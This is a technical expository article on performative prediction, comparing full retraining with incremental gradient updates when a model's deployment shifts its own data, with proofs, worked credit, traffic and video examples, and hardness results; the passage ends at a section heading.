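# Full retraining versus incremental updates when predictions change the data

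## Models that change their own future data

A predictive model is performative when its use changes the people or outcomes it makes predictions about. Such a model eventually stops fitting new data, and the operator usually responds by training it again. At each round, the operator can either refit the model completely to the latest data or adjust it slightly to fit them better. Each new version changes the data again, so this choice affects computing time and can also determine whether the model ever stabilizes.

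In a simple credit-scoring example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant has an elevated risk of default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with this case and calls it a simplified example. The example includes no measurement of how much interest rates affect defaults. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds that applicants may also change their payment patterns to earn a better score, which breaks the correlations the model learned from earlier customers.

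A travel-time forecast has the opposite effect, because showing a road as fast can make it slow, whereas the bank's rating of an applicant as risky makes the applicant riskier. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. The navigation system shows a small cross-country road as the fastest way home, so many drivers take it and it jams. Hardt (2026) uses the phrase "The model moves the data" for both effects in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*.

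### Terms and symbols

A model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, written together as θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one data point z, which usually consists of some features x (income, time of day) and an outcome y (default or not, minutes on the road). A common choice is the squared gap between prediction and outcome. The risk is the average loss over a whole distribution of data:

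Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z from D.

The gradient of the risk, ∇Risk, points in the direction in which changing the parameters raises the risk fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

In ordinary machine learning, the data distribution D is fixed. Here it depends on which model is deployed, or put into use. The distribution map assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues built such a map for a credit-scoring simulation. They started from a real data set with ten features and let applicants alter three of them (use of credit lines, number of open credit lines, number of real-estate loans), with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. An applicant who wants a low predicted risk then does best to shift those features from x to x − εθ, where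 a larger ε means the features are easier to manipulate. A real bank would not know this formula and could only deploy a model and observe who applies.

In the basic map, the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This is a strong simplification for any population that takes months to react.

The current risk minimiser, G(θ), is the model with the lowest risk on the data that the deployed model θ produces. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, so that θ = G(θ). A model's performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), is its risk on the data that its own deployment produces. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk.

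Stable and optimal models can differ, as a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Each coin has a label X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and heads then comes up with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The μ term is a pattern that exists without any model, and the ε term is the prediction's effect on the outcome. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

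When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model is θ = 0.25. It predicts heads 75% of the time for coins labelled +1, which matches how often heads comes up when that model is in use. The optimal model is θ = 0.333. It predicts heads 83% of the time for the same coins, and heads comes up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its error is lower because its more extreme predictions make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Refitting the model to those coins lowers θ to 0.267, so retraining moves the model away from the optimum.

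Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easier to check in practice than optimality. The operator can check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes. Checking that it is optimal would require knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would have produced, and those data do not exist until someone deploys it.

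### Two update rules

Let θₜ be the model in use at round t. The two procedures are these:

| | Full retraining | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)) | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ)) |
| Name in the literature | repeated risk minimization (RRM) | repeated gradient descent (RGD) |
| What one round needs | a complete refit on data from the deployed model | one gradient on data from the deployed model |

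The step size η sets how far an incremental update moves the parameters. If an update would take them outside their permitted range, the procedure moves them to the nearest permitted point. In this form, both the full retraining rule and the incremental rule assume that the operator sees the entire distribution D(θₜ). In practice, the operator has only a finite sample, which adds noise to either rule.

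In the coin example, suppose the first model was trained on data without feedback, so θ = μ = 0.2. Once that model is in use, the best fit to the coins is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, which full retraining deploys. The gradient at 0.2 is 2 × (0.2 − 0.24) = −0.08, so an incremental update with η = 0.1 deploys 0.208. Either update shifts the coins a little further, and the next round starts from new data. In this mild case, both sequences rise gradually to the stable model, 0.25.

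Why the stable model, when 0.333 has the lower performative risk? Because θ enters the performative risk in two places, once in the loss and once in the data, and both rules respond only to the first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, make this visible by splitting the performative risk of a candidate θ while some other model φ is in use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

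They call reducing the first term "learning", because it fits the model to the current data. They call reducing the bracket "steering", because the new model moves the data to where the risk is lower. Full retraining minimises the first term completely and the incremental update takes one gradient step on it, but neither formula contains the bracket. The ∇ in the incremental rule differentiates only the loss and holds D(θₜ) fixed. At θ = 0.25, the gradient on current coins is zero, although the performative risk is still falling at a rate of 0.1 per unit of θ.

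Neither rule repairs this omission, and taking smaller steps doesn't help. An operator who makes tiny updates every hour still ignores steering, as does one who refits once a year. Including the bracket would require knowing how D changes with θ, which takes either a model of the population's response or deliberate experiments on the population. Most operators have neither, which largely explains why retraining on current data is so common.

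### Sensitivity, curvature and smoothness

Whether either rule settles depends on the strength of the feedback and the shape of the loss, which are described by three constants. The following example illustrates them with invented figures for a single road. The model is one number θ, the forecast travel time in minutes, and the loss is the squared error (y − θ)².

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model moves. Formally, for any two models θ and θ′,

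W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that earth must travel to turn a heap shaped like one distribution into a heap shaped like the other. Suppose the service raises its forecast from 20 to 24 minutes, some drivers go elsewhere, and every trip on the road becomes 2 minutes shorter. The data have moved by 2 for a change of 4 in the parameter, so ε = 0.5.

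Sensitivity has no sign, so ε would be the same if the trips had instead become 2 minutes longer. The feedback coefficient b does have a sign, because it is the change in the average outcome when the prediction rises by one. The forecast on this road is self-negating, with b = −0.5, while the prediction for the coins is self-fulfilling, with b = +0.2.

Strong convexity, γ, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters change. The definition requires

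ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

If a trip takes 30 minutes, a forecast of 30 has zero loss and zero gradient, while a forecast of 33 has a squared loss of 9. Since 9 = (γ/2) × 3², squared loss has curvature γ = 2. A larger γ puts a tighter limit on how far the best fit can move when the data shift. If a shift changes the gradient by 1, the best fit moves by at most 1/γ, which is half a minute here. With γ = 0.02, the same shift could move it by 50 minutes.

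Joint smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient changes when either the parameters or the data change. Under squared error, a forecast of 30 minutes and a trip of 35 give a gradient of 2 × (30 − 35) = −10. The gradient becomes −12 if the trip takes 36 minutes, or −8 if the forecast is 31 instead. It changes by 2 per minute in both cases, so β = 2. Absolute error, |y − θ|, is not jointly smooth. With a forecast of 30, its gradient is +1 for a trip of 29.9 minutes and −1 for a trip of 30.1. The jump is the same size however close the two trips are to 30 minutes, so no finite β works.

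The operator chooses the loss and can usually find one with suitable values of γ and β, for example by adding a penalty on large parameters to raise γ. But ε is a property of the population that the operator can't choose, and it is the weak point of the theory. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe the restriction to weak and smoothly varying influence as "patently false in practice". Their main reason is that decisions can depend on thresholds. If physicians treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 50%, raising a patient's predicted risk from 49.9% to 50.1% leads to treatment, which abruptly changes the likely outcome. An arbitrarily small change in the model can then cause a jump in the data that no finite ε can describe. Results that rely on ε are best read as applying to populations that respond gradually.

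### Where the framework came from

The worry that forecasts can invalidate themselves is much older than machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative public forecast of the economy would set off activity that changes the outcome, and concluded that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting work. The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His parable describes a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent, and he contrasted it with Halley's comet, whose orbit predictions do not affect. He mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which defeats itself, only in a footnote. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, remarks that such prophecies had still attracted little attention.

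The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I promise" that perform an action instead of describing something. Sociologists of finance adopted the term. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts, MacKenzie and Millo found in 2003 that the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices had "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

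In 1954, economists answered Morgenstern with a theorem. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts, supposed that publishing a forecast P leads to the outcome R(P). They showed that if R is continuous and bounded, some forecast satisfies P = R(P), meaning that it comes true after people have reacted to it. In one dimension, this follows because a continuous line from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal.

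The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would need to know all of R, including how far people believe the forecast, and might never learn it. One could instead publish a forecast, watch the reaction, adjust, and publish again, which is essentially retraining. The philosopher Roger Buck read the 1954 theorem as a claim that such a sequence of corrected forecasts converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting misunderstanding of what they had proved. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the work of the 1950s left open how to find correct forecasts efficiently.

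Machine-learning researchers took up that neglected question in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues published their framework. They replaced the single public forecast with separate predictions for each person, and allowed deployment to change people's features as well as their outcomes. They also dropped the requirement that predictions come true. A stable model need only be the best available fit to the data it produces, which may still be a poor fit. They also studied the sequence of corrections, where each correction is either a complete refit or a single gradient step.

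*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* criticizes this literature for treating performativity as a technical problem whose solution is an equilibrium. It argues that performativity is a permanent condition of applied machine learning and calls for continuous institutional attention. That may well be right about institutions, but they still have to decide which model to deploy next and how much it should differ from the current one.

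## Full retraining to the best model for the latest data

The long-run result of full retraining depends on how G, the map from the deployed model to its refit, changes the distance between models. Suppose two banks with identical customers deploy different models and refit each month, each to its own data. If every refit shrinks the gap between their models by at least a fixed percentage, the banks converge to the same model, whatever models they started with. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens when the feedback is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

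### The contraction argument

Their theorem states that any two models θ and θ′ satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/γ.

The proof compares the risk of a candidate φ on two sets of data, f(φ) = Risk(φ, D(θ)) and f′(φ) = Risk(φ, D(θ′)). Let v = G(θ) − G(θ′) be the gap between the two refits.

Strong convexity limits this gap. Every loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, so the average f does too. Applying the definition from each refit in turn gives

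f(G(θ)) ≥ f(G(θ′)) + v·∇f(G(θ′)) + (γ/2)‖v‖²,

f(G(θ′)) ≥ f(G(θ)) + (γ/2)‖v‖².

The second line omits the gradient term. That term cannot be negative because G(θ) minimises f, so the inequality holds without it. Adding the two lines gives −v·∇f(G(θ′)) ≥ γ‖v‖².

Now G(θ′) minimises f′, so a step from it towards another permitted model cannot start downhill, and v·∇f′(G(θ′)) ≥ 0. Adding this to the previous result gives

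v·[∇f′(G(θ′)) − ∇f(G(θ′))] ≥ γ‖v‖².

The left side is at most ‖v‖ times the length of the bracket, so the bracket must be at least γ‖v‖ long.

The shift in the data also bounds the same bracket, which is the difference between one model's average gradients on two data distributions. By the definition of sensitivity, one distribution can be turned into the other by moving data points an average distance of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. By joint smoothness, moving a point changes its gradient by at most β times the distance moved, so the bracket's length is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Hence γ‖v‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem.

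When ρ is below 1, Banach's contraction theorem shows that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model. Each change of model is at most ρ times as large as the previous one, so the changes add up to a finite distance and the sequence approaches a limit. Refitting leaves that limit unchanged, so it is stable. There cannot be a second stable model, because G would leave the distance between the two unchanged, but G shrinks the distance between any two different models.

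Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this result an algorithmic analogue of the 1954 theorem on public forecasts. For ρ < 1, it proves the kind of convergence that Buck mistakenly thought the older theorem had proved.

After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance. Suppose the travel-time forecast starts 10 minutes from its stable value and the operator wants it within 0.1 minutes of that value. With ρ = 0.5, as on the example road, 7 rounds are enough. With ρ = 0.9 the bound gives 44 rounds, and with ρ = 0.99 it gives 459, which is 38 years of monthly retraining. Perdomo and colleagues state a slightly looser bound of log(R/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds, where R is the initial distance and δ is the target distance.

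Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that no better general rate exists, because on some problems the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to ρᵗ. A particular system may still settle much faster, because the constants ε and β describe the strongest reaction anywhere in the range of models and data, and γ describes the weakest curvature.

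### Why no assumption can go

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Without strong convexity, for example, a linear loss can make retraining jump between two extremes, however weak the feedback is. Farina and Perdomo note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that gradient descent can fail in such cases too.

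Their example for joint smoothness uses a loss with a corner:

ℓ = C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)².

The outcome y always equals ε times the deployed parameter. With ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40, deploying θ = 2 makes y = 0.2. The large first term then falls as θ decreases, until it goes flat at θ = −5, so the refit is −5. Deploying that makes y = −0.5. Now the first term falls as θ increases, until it goes flat at θ = 2, so the next refit is 2 and the cycle repeats.

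The best fit is at the corner, where θ = −1/y, and a modest change in y can move that corner to the other side of zero. For a smaller ε, a larger C produces the same kind of cycle, between 2 and −1/(2ε), so making the population less sensitive does not rule out cycling when the loss has this corner.

Their example for strong feedback is simpler. The loss is (y − θ)², so β = γ and ρ = ε. A deployed θ produces the outcome y = 1 + εθ, so the refit is G(θ) = 1 + εθ. If ε = 1, every round adds 1 to the model, and no stable model exists. If ε = 1.5, the model θ = −2 is stable, but retraining stays there only if it starts at exactly −2. Retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and keeps growing. Retraining from −2.1 makes the model decrease without bound.

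In practice, parameters usually have limits. If θ must stay between −10 and 10, the upward run stops at 10, where the outcome is 16 and the best permitted prediction is 10. That model is stable but fits badly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one stable model exists whenever the parameters have a closed and bounded range, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite. This example has three stable models, at −10, −2 and 10. A stable model can therefore exist even when feedback is strong, although retraining may not reach it or may end at a limit.

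### Retraining on a finite sample

When each refit uses a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues require ρ < ½. They show that retraining then comes within δ of the stable model and stays there, with probability at least 1 − p, if the sample at round t contains on the order of

(1/(εδ))ᵐ · log(t/p)

data points. Here m is the number of values in one data point, features and outcome together. They also assume that extreme values are rare.

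The stricter limit on ρ comes from adding two errors. A sample of this size lies within earth mover's distance εδ of the distribution D(θₜ). D(θₜ) lies within ε times the current model's distance from the stable model of the distribution that the stable model would produce. While the current model is more than δ from the stable model, the sum of these two bounds is at most twice the second, so each retraining shrinks the distance between the models by a factor of 2ρ instead of ρ. Once the current model is within δ, sampling noise can still move it, but not beyond δ again.

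The exponent m reflects how hard it is to approximate a distribution with samples in many dimensions. A sample is close to the population in earth mover's distance only if most of the population has a sample point nearby. With points 0.1 apart, it takes about 10 to cover a unit line, 100 to cover a unit square and 1,000 to cover a unit cube. With ten features, one outcome and εδ = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 billion data points per round, ignoring constant factors, which is more applicants than any bank has.

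This data requirement comes more from the proof than from retraining itself. A refit needs accurate averages of the loss and its gradient, which is a much weaker requirement than the proof's condition that the sample resemble the population in every detail. Farina and Perdomo have since found a different procedure whose total data requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

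### Past the threshold

When ρ reaches 1, retraining can fail to find a stable model. Another method might still find one, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

PPAD stands for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes it as covering problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

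A maze illustrates how both can be true. Its corridors are one-way, and every room has at most one entrance and at most one exit. A walker who starts in a room with only an exit must eventually reach a dead end, because the number of rooms is finite and returning to an earlier room would require an extra entrance. But if each room is labeled with 100 binary digits, there can be about 10³⁰ rooms, and the walker may pass through a large share of them.

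The standard problem in this class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. A stable model resembles an equilibrium because the operator cannot improve the fit to the current data by changing the model alone.

One construction by Anagnostides and colleagues hides an arbitrary fixed-point problem inside retraining. They choose a loss whose best fit is the average data point, and a population that responds to the model θ with data averaging

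(1 − c)θ + cT(θ).

T can be any map from the permitted models to themselves that stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and c is a small positive number. A model θ is then stable exactly when θ = T(θ), so finding a stable model is as hard as solving the original problem. The population's sensitivity is at most 1 + cL, which is close to 1 when c is small. But each refit moves the model only c times the distance from θ to T(θ), so when c is small, a model can look almost stable while it is far from solving the original problem.

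The problem is PPAD-hard even for squared loss and a population whose response is a linear function plus a constant, when each parameter must stay between 0 and 1. If τ is the permitted error in the condition for stability, this result holds when ρ can be as large as 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for τ = 0.001. Without the limits on the parameters, the problem would be a set of linear equations, which a computer solves easily. With them, each of the d parameters can be 0, 1 or in between, which gives 3ᵈ combinations.

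The problem is still tractable when ρ is very close to 1, so the change from tractable to hard is abrupt. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for ρ up to about 1 plus a multiple of τ⁴. They also cite a 2025 result by Diakonikolas that extends the range to 1 plus a multiple of τ, with a running time that grows as a power of 1/τ.

The hardness result depends on the unproved belief that PPAD problems have no efficient algorithm. This belief is separate from the exponential time hypothesis, under which a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint from October 2026 that proved the hypothesis false. Disproving the hypothesis does not by itself give an efficient algorithm for PPAD problems.

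Another result by Anagnostides and colleagues does not depend on such a belief. If a method learns about the population only by deploying a model and seeing the refit, the number of deployments it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. This is the more relevant limit for an operator who does not know how people respond, because every query requires a real deployment.

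### What hardness means for a particular system

Both worst-case results rule out a method that is guaranteed to work for every population. One assumes that the belief about PPAD is correct, and the other applies only to methods restricted to refits. A particular bank's model may still settle. In the construction above, the data almost match whatever model the operator deploys, and few real populations behave like that.

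When a model has only one parameter, its operator can find a stable forecast even if feedback is strong enough that full retraining might oscillate forever. Suppose a forecast of travel time on a road must lie between 10 and 60 minutes. The operator deploys the midpoint, 35, and refits. As long as the refit changes continuously with the forecast, a refit above 35 means that some stable forecast lies between 35 and 60, and a refit below 35 means that one lies between 10 and 35. Each repetition halves the remaining range, so nine rounds narrow it to about 0.1 minutes.

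Game theorists have faced the same question. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) reports a proof by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein that no method of adapting to past rounds converges efficiently to an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game. The computer scientist Noam Nisan drew a lesson for anyone who hopes their own game is easy: "it's on you to provide the argument why it would be". An operator with ρ above 1 likewise needs some specific knowledge of how the population responds.

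Such knowledge may sometimes help. In strategic classification, people alter their features to get a better decision. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding a stable model may be easier in the usual version of this problem, but they leave the question open. They proved hardness only for a variant in which the decision-maker also sets the penalties for altering features.

An operator can also accept a stable mixture of models, which is weaker than a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo's procedure produces a list of models, and the operator draws one at random for each deployment. The mixture is stable because no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data. For example, suppose an event happens if the forecast is below 50% and not otherwise. No single forecast is right, but an even mixture of 50% and 49.9% is almost stable because the event then happens half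 the time.

Farina and Perdomo's method finds a mixture for any population response, however strong or abrupt, as long as the loss is convex. It needs roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments, where τ is the permitted excess loss, while the number needed by earlier methods grew as a power of 1/τ. This matters because deployments are often scarcer than data. They imagine a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

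When ρ is at most 1 and the other assumptions of the contraction theorem hold, the average of the models in the mixture is a stable model. The number of deployments needed does not grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas the bound for full retraining goes to infinity. When ρ is just below 1, full retraining still works but is a poor choice if deployments are expensive.

### Conditions on predictions instead of parameters

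The contraction theorem uses distances between parameters, which makes it a poor fit for neural networks. Their loss is generally not convex in the parameters. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also changes the parameters but not the predictions, which are usually all that people see and react to.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measured the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever kind of model produces it. They proved that full retraining converges to a unique stable set of predictions if

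√(Cσ) · M/γ < 1.

Here γ and M are the curvature and steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction. Roughly, C limits how many times rarer a deployment can make any kind of data point. The sensitivity σ limits how far the data shift, measured by the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change in how often each data point occurs.

This measure is more demanding than earth mover's distance. It becomes infinite if a new model leads people to produce data that never occurred under the old one, so it rules out cases where all applicants move to new feature values.

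Mofakhami and colleagues show why they could not keep the earth mover's distance. In their counterexample, a model with slope u predicts u times the feature. The loss is lowest at a prediction of 3.75, and deploying the model makes everyone's feature equal to u (after rescaling). The next slope is therefore 3.75/u, and retraining alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. This cycle continues no matter how small they make the sensitivity in earth mover's distance.

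The condition above also requires that averaging the predictions of any two permitted models gives the predictions of another permitted model. Neural networks of a fixed size usually don't meet this requirement. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result with squared error. If 2√(Cσ)·M/γ is below 1 and the network can approximate the best possible predictions to within an error κ, retraining approaches a neighbourhood of size proportional to κ around the stable predictions. A large network can make κ small, but the theorem assumes that each refit finds the best network, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

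They tested the idea on credit data with a two-layer network of six hidden units. In their simulation, rejected applicants redraw the features that are easy to manipulate. An applicant's chance of rejection is the predicted risk plus a fixed amount r. The contraction factor, which must be below 1, is then (1 − r)/r in the basic theorem and twice that for neural networks. The basic guarantee therefore requires r above ½, and the one for neural networks requires r above ⅔.

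Retraining settled at r = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. But r is the lowest chance of rejection any applicant faces, so the neural-network guarantee applies only to a bank that rejects at least two thirds of even its safest applicants. The experiment shows that the conditions can hold with a neural network, but gives little evidence that they hold in ordinary lending.

Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the condition by weighting differences between predictions by the data that the deployed model produces. The condition becomes √σ·M/γ < 1, with σ redefined to match. They proved that this condition cannot be loosened in general for full retraining under these assumptions, although methods that reuse old datasets can work under a somewhat looser one. Their theorem again requires that averages of permitted models be permitted, so it does not directly cover networks of a fixed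 size.

For a narrower class of responses, Hardt replaces such bounds with an exact formula. Suppose the average time people spend watching video x is s(x) + b·f(x), where f(x) is the deployed prediction and s(x) reflects the video's quality. If the model can represent any function, the refit under squared loss matches this average separately for each video:

fₜ₊₁(x) = s(x) + b·fₜ(x).

The formula does not involve how often each video appears, so deployment can change those frequencies in any way, as long as no video disappears from the data. Unless it starts at the stable model, retraining converges if and only if b is strictly between −1 and 1.

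Adding a penalty λf(x)² to the loss can make retraining converge under stronger feedback, because it divides the right side of the formula by 1 + λ. With b = 3 and λ = 6, the error is multiplied by 3/7 each round, and the predictions settle at s(x)/4. They rank the videos by quality but have the wrong scale. Without the penalty, the only stable model is −s(x)/2, which ranks the videos in reverse.

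Here the penalty produces a more useful model than the original stable one. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

When a system is known to follow Hardt's formula, its stable model can be easy to calculate even if strong feedback makes retraining move away from it. Without a penalty, each change in the predictions is exactly b times the previous one, so the operator can calculate b from three consecutive models. The stable model is then s(x)/(1 − b), provided b is not 1. With noisy samples the calculation is only approximate, and if b or s(x) drifts between rounds, the ratio of successive changes no longer identifies b.

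## Incremental updates with one gradient step per deployment

An incremental update moves the model only part of the way towards a target, and the move itself shifts that target. In the worst case, incremental updates can't handle stronger feedback than full retraining can, because both procedures have the same limit, ε = γ/β.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a video platform forecasts how many minutes people will watch a video, and promotes videos with high forecasts. When the forecast is θ, people watch for 10 + 0.5θ minutes on average, so the stable forecast is 20. The loss is half the squared error, which makes γ and β both 1, and ε is 0.5.

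The platform starts with a forecast of 10 and a step size of 0.2. While it uses that forecast, it records an average watch time of 15 minutes. The gradient of the loss at the deployed forecast is 10 − 15 = −5, so the platform raises the forecast by 0.2 × 5 = 1, to 11. Projection, the correction that keeps a model within its permitted range, is not needed here. The platform then deploys 11, the average watch time rises to 15.5, and the next round uses new data.

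The next two forecasts are 11.9 and 12.71. The distance to the stable forecast goes from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29, so each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance. If the average watch time stayed at 20 regardless of the forecast, the same step size would remove a fifth. Full retraining would give forecasts of 15 and then 17.5, halving the distance each time. It comes within 0.1 minutes of the stable forecast after 7 deployments, while the gradient steps take 44.

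### Why the error shrinks

The general proof follows the distance to the stable model through one update. Let θₛ be the stable model, e = θ − θₛ the error of the deployed model, and g = ∇Risk(θ, D(θ)) the gradient that the operator computes. Expanding the square gives

‖new error‖² ≤ ‖e‖² − 2η g·e + η²‖g‖².

This inequality still holds after projection. The permitted range is convex and contains θₛ, so moving to the nearest permitted point never increases the distance to θₛ.

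The update makes progress if g·e is large enough. To bound it, compare g with the gradient that the same model would have on the stable model's data:

g·e = ∇Risk(θ, D(θₛ))·e + [∇Risk(θ, D(θ)) − ∇Risk(θ, D(θₛ))]·e.

The data in the first term are fixed, and θₛ is the best fit to them, so strong convexity makes that term at least γ‖e‖². The bracket exists only because the deployed model has shifted the data. Sensitivity and joint smoothness limit its length to εβ‖e‖, so at worst it subtracts εβ‖e‖². Hence

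g·e ≥ (γ − εβ)‖e‖².

With fixed data, the bound would be γ‖e‖². Feedback replaces γ with γ − εβ, which *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) calls the effective strong convexity of the problem. In the video example it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so each update removes half as much of the error as it would with fixed data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain geometrically that the shifting data bias every step, but below the threshold the bias is too small to turn the step against the direction of progress on the stable model's data.

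The last term, η²‖g‖², measures the risk of overshooting. If θₛ lies inside the permitted range, the gradient there is zero, so g is the difference between the gradients at θ and at θₛ. The change in parameters contributes at most β‖e‖ to that difference and the change in data at most εβ‖e‖. The complete bound is then

‖new error‖² ≤ [1 − 2η(γ − εβ) + 2η²β²(1 + ε²)] ‖e‖².

For a small enough η, the term in η outweighs the term in η², so the error shrinks whenever ε < γ/β. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the step size that makes the bracket smallest,

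η = (γ − εβ) / (2β²(1 + ε²)),

and prove that each update then multiplies the error by at most 1 − η(γ − εβ)/2. For the video forecast, this step size is exactly 0.2 and the guaranteed factor is 0.95, compared with the actual 0.9.

This proof does not cover a stable model at the edge of the permitted range. If the platform capped forecasts at 15 minutes, the stable forecast would be 15, but people would watch for 17.5 minutes on average, so the gradient would be −2.5, not zero. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers this case with a different proof, which also assumes that the performative risk changes at a bounded rate.

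### How the threshold was settled

Perdomo and colleagues gave the first convergence proof for gradient steps, but it covered less feedback than their theorem on full retraining. It requires η ≤ 2/(β + γ) and

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

With η = 0.2, the limit for the video platform would be about 0.38, so the theorem does not apply to its ε of 0.5, even though the forecasts clearly converge. As the step size approaches zero, the limit rises to γ/(β + γ), which is 0.5 here, half of γ/β. Since γ cannot exceed β, the remaining gap is at most a factor of two, and it almost vanishes when β is much larger than γ. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether the gap was a fundamental difference between the procedures or an artefact of their analysis.

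The stricter convergence condition was an artefact of the earlier analysis, which uses a classical inequality that allows large steps but replaces the curvature γ with the smaller βγ/(β + γ). The proof by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues uses smaller steps and keeps all of γ.

Smaller steps make the guaranteed convergence much slower. In the credit-scoring simulation described below, γ is about 0.054 and β is about 4.72. With ε = 0.001, the earlier theorem guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the error after about 320 updates, and the later one after about 169,000. Full retraining is guaranteed to achieve the same reduction in two rounds. The later theorem determines when gradient steps can converge, but its bound is a poor estimate of how long they take.

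To show that no proof could extend the range further, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues constructed a system in which the outcome y always equals 1 + εθ and the loss is

ℓ(y; θ) = −βyθ + (γ/2)θ².

When β = γ = 1, this is half the squared error apart from a term that does not involve θ. An update with step size η gives

θₜ₊₁ = [1 − η(γ − εβ)] θₜ + ηβ.

If ε is greater than γ/β, the bracket exceeds 1 for every positive step size, so every update moves the model further from the stable one. For example, full retraining diverged from the stable model at −2 when β = γ = 1 and ε = 1.5. With the same values, gradient steps starting from 0 with η = 0.1 produce 0.1, 0.205 and 0.315, so the distance to −2 grows by 5% each time. A smaller η slows the divergence, but no schedule of positive step sizes can reverse it.

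When ε = γ/β, the bracket is 1, every update adds ηβ, and no stable model exists. Strong convexity is necessary because with γ = 0, the bracket is 1 + ηεβ, which exceeds 1 no matter how weak the feedback is.

Changing the units of the parameters does not help either. If a service measures its forecast in seconds instead of minutes, ε becomes 60 times smaller because one unit of forecast now has less effect. But the gradient's response to the data, β, also becomes 60 times smaller, and γ becomes 3,600 times smaller, so εβ/γ stays the same.

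A guarantee that covers every population with a given ε therefore has the same limit, γ/β, for both procedures. However, the predictions in the counterexample are self-fulfilling. When outcomes move against the prediction, small steps can succeed where full retraining fails.

### One observation per step

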